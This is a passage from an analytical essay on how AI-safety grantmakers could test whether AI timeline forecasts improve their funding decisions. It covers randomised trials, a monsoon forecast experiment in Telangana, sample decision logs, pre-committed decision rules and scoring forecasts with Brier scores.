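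Citations to papers and later funding can both reflect a subject's popularity. If a widely read forecast makes a subject popular, papers on it will get more citations, and a funder that followed the forecast will look successful even if the forecast was wrong. Later funding is an even less independent measure, because much of it comes from the same few funders, who may believe the same forecast.

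Early results can mislead as well. MATS began very small, and Berger writes that many of the grantees that became most important didn't look important at first. A few such grants may account for most of a portfolio's value. If 1% of grants produce most of the good, a funder with 355 grants can expect three or four of these successes, and one extra could easily be luck.

Most retrospective accounts come from the funders themselves. A former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund focused on the fund's shortcomings, and readers of the draft said it sounded too negative. Coefficient Giving's account is much more positive. Both are useful for learning how a fund was run, but a comparison needs the share of grants that worked. Outsiders would struggle to calculate that share for the Long-Term Future Fund because, as Bergal and colleagues announced, its grantees have been able to opt out of public reports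 since 2021.

An independent panel could reduce some of these problems by rating every grant three years later against the aims in its application. The panel would still favor work that is fashionable among its members, but this would bias the comparison less if the panel didn't know which grants involved a model and the two groups of grants were otherwise alike.

### Randomising inside one funder

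A single funder can create two similar groups of applications by choosing half at random and showing reviewers a timeline model's output for only that half. Both groups then come from the same pool of applicants, in the same year, under the same rules. Reviewers who expect advanced AI soon are spread across both.

The number of grants this takes depends on how much the model helps. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model, *p*₂ the rate with it and *p̄* their average, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

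*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

grants in each group. With 30% of ordinary grants succeeding, this gives:

| Success rate with the model | Grants needed in each group | Years for a team making 200 grants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | about 1,375 | almost 14 |
| 40% | about 355 | 3.6 |
| 50% | about 93 | just under 1 |

A ten-point improvement would be a very good result for a forecast. Detecting it would take more than three years of grants, plus a few more years before the panel could judge the last of them. Under the AI Futures team's November forecast, AI would be doing most AI research by then.

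Finding out whether the model changes decisions is much quicker than finding out whether it improves them. Two reviewers score each application without seeing each other's scores. In one group of applications neither reviewer has the model, and in the other one reviewer does. Suppose pairs without the model disagree about funding 20% of the time, and pairs in which one reviewer has it disagree 30% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 290 applications in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so it could have finished such a test in about eight months. A funder that found no extra disagreement could stop there, because the model can't improve decisions without changing them.

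Reviewers can't forget a forecast once they have read it, and they often read about AI timelines. So the model's output should be something they couldn't know otherwise, such as an estimate of each project's value if powerful AI arrived by 2028, by 2032 or later, weighted by the model's probabilities. A third group of applications could get the same estimate with an expert panel's probabilities. If that group did as well as the group using the model's probabilities, the funder could stop paying for the model.

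Giving the model to some reviewers permanently and withholding it from others would avoid this leakage, but differences in reviewers' skill would make the model's effect harder to measure. If 5% of the variation in success comes from who did the reviewing, detecting the ten-point improvement would take at least 18 reviewers on each side, however many grants they make. Few AI safety funders have 36 reviewers, so it is more practical to choose at random, for each application, whether the reviewer uses the model.

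The Survival and Flourishing Fund could run an unusually precise version of this comparison, since its software already simulates what would happen if Tallinn delegated differently. Each recommender would enter marginal utility functions, then a randomly chosen group would see a model's output before everyone revised their numbers. Running the algorithm on the original and revised functions would show how much each organisation's funding changed. The revisions by recommenders who hadn't seen the output would show how much money moves after ordinary reflection.

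In every version of this experiment, all the grants share one future. Grants based on a forecast of early arrival will all do better if powerful AI arrives in 2029 and worse if it arrives in 2045. Hundreds of grants can show whether the model helps reviewers choose better projects for the future that occurs, but they provide only one test of its forecast arrival date.

### The monsoon trial

Economists have already run randomised trials of forecasts in agriculture, where the problem has the same structure. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, studied farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, who must decide how much land to plant, and with what, before they know when the monsoon will begin. In the past, a three-week delay in the monsoon has cut rice yields by 2.7–4.5% and cotton yields by 6.9–11.5%.

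The team randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast of when the rains would begin, 50 to receive an insurance policy that paid out if the rains came late, and 100 to receive neither. Each group had about five households per village. The forecast came roughly 40 days before the monsoon, and the team told farmers that it had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. At 74%, it was slightly more reliable than the 70% model in the example of the funder with two projects. The farmers who didn't receive it also had some information. At the start, 65% of the whole sample had heard something about the coming season, mostly from other farmers.

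To keep the information from spreading, the team randomised whole villages and chose villages some distance apart. In each forecast village, it also surveyed two or three households that hadn't been given the forecast, to see whether they had heard it anyway. A funder would need a similar check on whether its reviewers share forecasts with each other.

The trial is so useful because the team measured every link between the forecast and the result. In May 2022, before the forecast, each farmer spread ten beans across two-week periods to show when the monsoon might come. The team repeated the exercise about two weeks later. By then, farmers' beliefs in forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those in villages with neither forecast nor insurance.

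The forecast also changed farmers' choices, but in opposite directions, so the change is hard to see in the average. It predicted an ordinary monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late one and bad news for those who had expected an early one. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon planted more land and more cash crops, and their index of farm investment was 0.31 standard deviations higher than that of similar farmers who had no forecast. Farmers whose expectations were in the middle changed little. Those who had expected an early monsoon cut back by 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance by itself, but the difference between the early and late groups was very clear.

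In a funder's experiment, a model's forecast of 2033 would probably push a reviewer who expected 2028 towards slower projects, and one who expected 2045 towards quicker ones. These shifts could cancel out, so a funder that looked only at the average might conclude that the model had no effect. The funder has to ask reviewers for their own probabilities before showing them the forecast, then analyse those who expected earlier and later dates separately.

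The effects on farmers' welfare were positive but less certain. In November, food consumption per person was 7% higher in forecast villages and an overall welfare index was 0.06 standard deviations higher, but both results only just pass the usual significance test. Farm profits didn't track investment as closely as expected, partly because floods hit many villages in July. Profits matched the theory much better among farmers whom the floods missed. Burlig and colleagues had planned, in their preregistered analysis, to divide farmers into two groups, but they used three because about 40% had expected roughly what the forecast predicted. Other ways of dividing the farmers gave similar results.

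The larger limitation is that the forecast was right in 2022, so the trial measured the value of a correct forecast. The forecast was wrong in about a quarter of past years. If a wrong forecast does as much harm as a correct one does good, the average benefit over many years would be roughly half of what the team measured. Repeating the experiment would show whether the benefit is that much smaller. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a trial across several other states in the 2025 season.

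The insurance villages are also worth copying because they let the team compare the forecast with another way of helping the same farmers. The two interacted, since insurance raised investment only among farmers who expected an early or average monsoon. A funder could spend the same amount on extra expert interviews for one group of applications and on a timeline model for another, and see which improves more decisions.

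### Investors who bet on fast progress

Investments are easier to evaluate than grants, and some people in this circle invested in AI early. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, were among Anthropic's first investors. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that has since failed, later bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares. Large returns on such investments would be evidence that someone foresaw AI progress, if the returns were still large after three corrections.

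One is for market risk. Finance researchers split an investment's return into a part that anyone could have earned by taking the same risk and a remainder called alpha:

return − safe rate = alpha + beta × (market return − safe rate) + luck

Beta measures how strongly an investment moves with the market. Suppose an AI portfolio gains 60% in a year when the market gains 20% and government bonds pay 4%. With a beta of 1.5, an investor would expect a return of 4 + 1.5 × 16, or 28%, for the risk taken, and the other 32 points are alpha or luck. If technology shares as a group gained 50%, most of those 32 points came from holding technology shares. An evaluator would subtract the sector's gain to measure skill at choosing companies, but would keep it to test the forecast of someone who bought the whole sector because they expected advanced AI soon.

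Luck takes longer to rule out. If the portfolio's true alpha is 10% a year and its unexplained swings are about 30% a year, an investor needs roughly 36 years of returns to show that the alpha isn't zero. With an alpha of 30%, four years would be enough. But out of 100 investors who each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about three will beat it five years running by luck alone, and those three are the ones likely to be giving advice. AI shares also rise and fall together, so a bet on AI is close to a single bet however many shares it includes.

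The model's contribution is the hardest thing to isolate. Someone who made money on Anthropic may have known the founders, had access to a private funding round or been impressed by a chatbot. Stake sizes can help, because investors choose how much to stake and small changes in probability should visibly change their portfolios. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, someone with a probability *p* of winning an even-money bet should stake a share 2*p* − 1 of their wealth. An investor whose estimate rises from 55% to 65% because of a model should therefore raise the stake from 10% to 30% of their wealth. If the stake stays the same when the model's forecast changes, the profits came from something other than the model.

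Each time a forecasting group revised its dates, an investor could toss a coin to decide whether to trade on the revision. This would isolate the model's effect, but very slowly. If acting on a revision earned an extra 2% over the next three months, and returns ordinarily swung by 10% over that period, the investor would need nearly 800 revisions to be reasonably sure of detecting the gain. At four revisions a year, that would take almost 200 years. The investor would learn more, and sooner, by keeping a dated note of the reasons for each trade.

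A profitable forecast may also be of little use to a grantmaker. An investor profits if AI companies do well, but the grantmaker wants AI to be safe, and the same investment might bring the danger sooner. Even if the grantmaker timed a bet perfectly, it would still have to find projects that could use the extra money before powerful AI arrives.

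## What should be written down in advance, and who does so?

A funder that wants to know whether a timeline model improves its choices should write down its plan before it reads the model's output, because nobody can reconstruct that plan honestly afterwards. Several organisations already record forecasts and later check their accuracy, but none of them records which choices the forecasts changed.

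A decision log would record that. Each entry takes five steps:

1. Write the plan without the model: the options, what they cost, the funder's own probability, and the option it would pick today.
2. Save the model's output, with its version, inputs and date.
3. Record the choice and the reasons, including when the model changed nothing. Otherwise the log fills up with successes.
4. Forecast the results of every option, including the rejected one.
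5. Set a review date and name a reviewer who did not make the choice.

Forecasting both options is less extra work than it sounds, because funders already do it in their heads. Muehlhauser (2016) explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that Open Philanthropy bases its grant decisions on judgements about what will happen if it makes a grant and what will happen if it doesn't.

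### A sample log

Suppose a funder can spend $2 million on either a two-year research grant or a ten-year training programme. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of the funder with two projects, whose threshold was 46%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Options: $2 million over two years to build tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, or $200,000 a year for ten years to train safety researchers |
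| 1 December | Our probability that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2036: 40% |
| 1 December | Value of the research grant: 10 if it does, 2 if not. Value of the training programme: 3 if it does, 8 if not |
| 1 December | Plan without the model: the training programme (6.0 against 5.2) |
| 8 December | Model's output: 61%. Version and inputs saved |
| 15 December | Choice: the research grant (6.9 against 5.0), because we now accept the 61% |
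| 15 December | By the end of 2028, the researchers release a working test: 80%. At least two AI companies use it: 50% |
| 15 December | If another donor pays for the training programme, it has 20 trainees by the end of 2028: 70% |
| 15 December | Early check on the model: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $400 billion a year by the end of 2027. The model gives 60%. We would have said 30% |
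| Reviews | January 2029 and January 2037 |

The 2037 review will fail if nobody can agree on what "powerful AI" meant. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that many old forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to judge. A panel could settle the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The funder could adopt the same test and name a substitute in case the panel has closed by then.

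In January 2029 the reviewer scores each forecast with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose the researchers released their test (a score of 0.04) but only one company used it (0.25). Another donor paid for the training programme, which reached 25 trainees (0.09). Revenue passed $400 billion, so on the early check the model scores 0.16 and the funder's own guess 0.49.

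Those scores measure accuracy. To score the decision, the reviewer estimates the payoffs again. With one company using the test instead of two, the reviewer might cut the research grant's value under early arrival from 10 to 8. At a 61% probability of early arrival, the grant is then worth 5.7, compared with 5.0 for the training programme. Switching to the grant still looks right, but the estimated gain falls from 1.9 to 0.7.

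That gain depends on whether the funder was right to raise its probability all the way to 61% because of the model. If the right probability was still 40%, the switch lost 1.6. With the new payoffs, the switch breaks even at about 55%. The revenue check favours the model, since its forecast made the outcome twice as likely as the funder's did, but one check is weak evidence. A few dozen entries with several checks each would be much better. The reviewer could then add up the estimated gains and losses from every switch, count zero for each unchanged plan, and compare the total with what the model cost.

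The rejected option is the hardest part to score. If no donor paid for the training programme, the reviewer would have to judge it by similar programmes elsewhere, which may have had better staff or easier recruiting.

AI systems could forecast each option cheaply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, while hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But a log needs conditional forecasts, which answer questions such as "if we fund this, what happens?" About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at those, and experts thought in November 2026 that they were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts can also mislead because programmes that win funding are often the stronger ones, so a forecaster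 may give a high probability of success "if funded" even when the money makes little difference.

### Rules made before the number arrives

A funder can keep a perfect log even if the model's forecasts have no effect on its decisions. Suppose the staff already want to make the research grant. If the model gives a 61% chance of early arrival, they write that early arrival is likely. If it gives 35%, they write that a one-in-three chance is too large to ignore. Both reasons are defensible, but the staff would have chosen the grant with either forecast.

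Before anyone runs the model, the funder writes down a decision rule, such as: "At 55% or more, we fund the research grant. Below 40%, we fund the training programme. In between, the committee decides." If the model then gives 35% and the staff choose the research grant anyway, they have broken their own rule, and the log will record that. The rule also commits the funder to saying what it would do with the opposite output before it has any reason to shade the answer. Leaving the middle range to the committee does little harm, because the two options are worth almost the same near the 46% threshold.

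The rule has to specify whose forecast counts, because a funder that can choose the forecaster after seeing the dates isn't bound by it. Suppose a funder had promised to move money into urgent work once the AI Futures Project's median for an Automated Coder fell before 2029. Kokotajlo's median would have triggered the rule in spring 2026, but Lifland's would not have, even in August.

Model builders can also game a funding rule. If they know the money is released at a forecast of 55%, they can shorten an assumed doubling time until the model gives 56%. The funder can guard against this by fixing the inputs in advance, or by using a model whose builders gain nothing from the grant.

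Breaking the rule will sometimes be sensible because something has happened that nobody foresaw. The funder should then record the override and the reason at the time. One override in ten decisions is probably good judgement, but eight in ten would mean the rule has little effect on the funder's decisions.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The closest thing to such rules today is the capability threshold, where an AI company announces that it will apply certain safeguards if one of its systems shows a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, had four levels, from low to critical, in each of four risk areas. A system reached "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it helped an expert develop a novel threat, or gave meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training.

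These thresholds tie action to measured ability rather than to a forecast, so no one has to argue about timelines. But the company learns that it needs a safeguard only once the dangerous system exists. That is soon enough if the safeguard takes a week to install. Better protection against theft by a foreign government may take years, so the company needs a forecast to start on it in time.

An AI developer could ask forecasters how likely it is to cross its own risk thresholds, and start preparing once they put the chance at, say, 30%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast OpenAI's risk levels for 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the chemical and biological level would rise from medium to high, and it did. Under a 30% rule, OpenAI would have started preparing in time. It would also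 have prepared for "persuasion", which forecasters put at 40%. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast.

Companies can change their thresholds at any time, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Changes can be improvements, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. But if a company can change a rule just before the rule would constrain it, outsiders can't rely on that rule much. A funder's own rules have the same weakness. To reduce it, the funder could keep every old version, record why it changed each one, and apply changes only to decisions at least six months away.

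Outsiders also need to see whether a company has crossed a threshold. Unlike the others, Anthropic's rule on a doubling in the pace of AI progress can be triggered by a forecast, but even the present pace is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, a range that runs from below a doubling to above it. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and according to Mother Jones, METR's access depends on Anthropic's policy.

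### Forecasts about grants

Coefficient Giving has the longest record of forecasting its own grants. It began in early 2016, to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its decisions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. The published accuracy analysis, Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew a grant. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

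The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had scored about 0.21 on different questions. Staff were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were weaker at telling which grants would meet their goals, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on this measure, called resolution. One plausible reason, which Prieto reports, is that staff make most of these forecasts in "seconds or minutes". Predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight.

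The staff's form has columns for the probability, the prediction, its date, the score and comments, but not for other ways the funder could have used the money or for any model the grantmaker consulted. Staff enter predictions in the database only after the funder approves the grant, so the record contains no rejected options. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grants, a staff member said they weren't sure, and that decision-makers probably treated predictions as one piece of evidence among others.

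GiveWell, which recommends grants to health and poverty programmes, keeps a similar record. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that its researchers gave a 10–20% chance happened 25% of the time, and events that they thought likely happened somewhat less often than they expected. Some forecasts came due before anyone could score them. In January 2022, for instance, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate a water-treatment programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. By then, it didn't have enough new data to update the rating. The review date in a log should therefore be set for when the data should be available.

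GiveWell also put some of its funding questions to the public on Metaculus, and the organisers offered prizes for useful comments. GiveWell's researchers judged the comments without seeing who wrote them. The top-rated comment described several ways in which a study of free eyeglasses could be biased, and another raised an effect on water tests that GiveWell had hardly considered. GiveWell praised these comments but didn't report that any of them had changed a grant.

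GiveWell does something close to keeping a decision log when it forecasts its own future decisions, such as whether it will fund more hospital programmes of a certain kind by 2027. If researchers also recorded what they would decide after each possible study result, they would have a pre-committed rule. Because GiveWell's forecasts concern health programmes, they show that a funder can keep such records but not that AI models would help it.

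### Scoring the AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress in 2025 with the pace in the scenario. They found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. An update gave a preliminary figure of about 75% as of July.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose at roughly a third of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

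The main figure depends on how the graders average. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that 7 of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average, which was less favorable to their scenario.

The time-horizon result is a good reason to save the model's exact output. METR's measurements ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. Someone who had saved the graph would therefore have graded the same forecast very differently from someone who had saved the model's path. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's own contribution to progress was five months ahead of the story, but the OpenAI data that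 Naam cites suggest the opposite.

Four of the 38 resolved questions from the persuasion tournament concerned AI test results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the outcomes of those four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

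Across all subjects, individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. A funder testing a complicated model should therefore record a simple trend line's forecasts alongside the model's, to see whether the trend line alone would have led to the same choice. The funder also could not use the tournament to decide whose risk estimate to believe, because accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk.

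LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) scored himself and others in October. The table shows some of these forecasts alongside those from the AI Digest survey and AI 2027.

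| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
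| SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% |

A funder can't correct every forecast by the same factor, because most forecasts were too low but some were accurate or too high. Half of the respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The respondents were nearly right on two of five technical tests but too optimistic about software repair. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, and only about 0.6% did.

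All this scoring measures accuracy, and neither the AI Futures Project's grading nor the tournament records decisions made using the forecasts. LEAP goes further than the others because it surveys the same people again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this lets researchers track how individuals update their beliefs. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

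That records changes in beliefs, and a question about plans could also show whether decisions changed. The panel includes industry leaders and policy researchers who make real decisions, so the institute could ask each of them to name one that depends on when AI arrives, and ask again nine months later whether it had changed.

### What logging costs

Keeping the log takes staff time. If an entry like the sample takes four hours, a team making 200 grants a year would spend 800 hours on its log, nearly half of one person's working year. Coefficient Giving is already short of grantmaker time. It would be more sensible to log only large, hard-to-undo decisions that are close enough to the threshold for a forecast to plausibly reverse them. Logging twenty of those would take 80 hours. The funder has to select them before it sees the model's output, or it will tend to select the ones that make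 the model look good.

Reviews are easy to put off. At Open Philanthropy, 487 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had not been scored, even though the form was short. Many were left until the grant came up for renewal, when the grantmaker would be talking to the grantee anyway. Reviews of a log that needs new estimates of two payoffs would probably fall further behind unless someone is assigned to do them.

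People will still have to do this work as forecasts improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that, because AI forecasters are improving so fast, the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts.

Disclosure is another drawback. A grantee would learn from a published log that its funder expected it to miss its main goal, and every applicant would learn the threshold for funding. Companies have more to lose. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research.

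Keeping a record also changes what people write. The same reader who asked about grant decisions suggested that a grantmaker who wants to sell a project might inflate a forecast to 90%, which could explain the poor results at that level. Prieto warns that because grantmakers usually score their own predictions, they may choose events that are easy to predict or read an ambiguous result in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. Someone who expects outsiders to read the log will also tend to give the reasons that sound best. It helps if the reviewer grades the model and not the staff, and if nobody's promotion depends on the scores.

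A funder can keep its entries private and still prove when it wrote them. A standard computer program turns each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one letter. The funder publishes the hash on the day of the decision without revealing the file's contents. Years later, it gives the original file to an auditor, who runs the same program and compares the hashes. A match proves that nobody has edited the entry since that day, but not that the funder meant to carry out the plan it wrote down.
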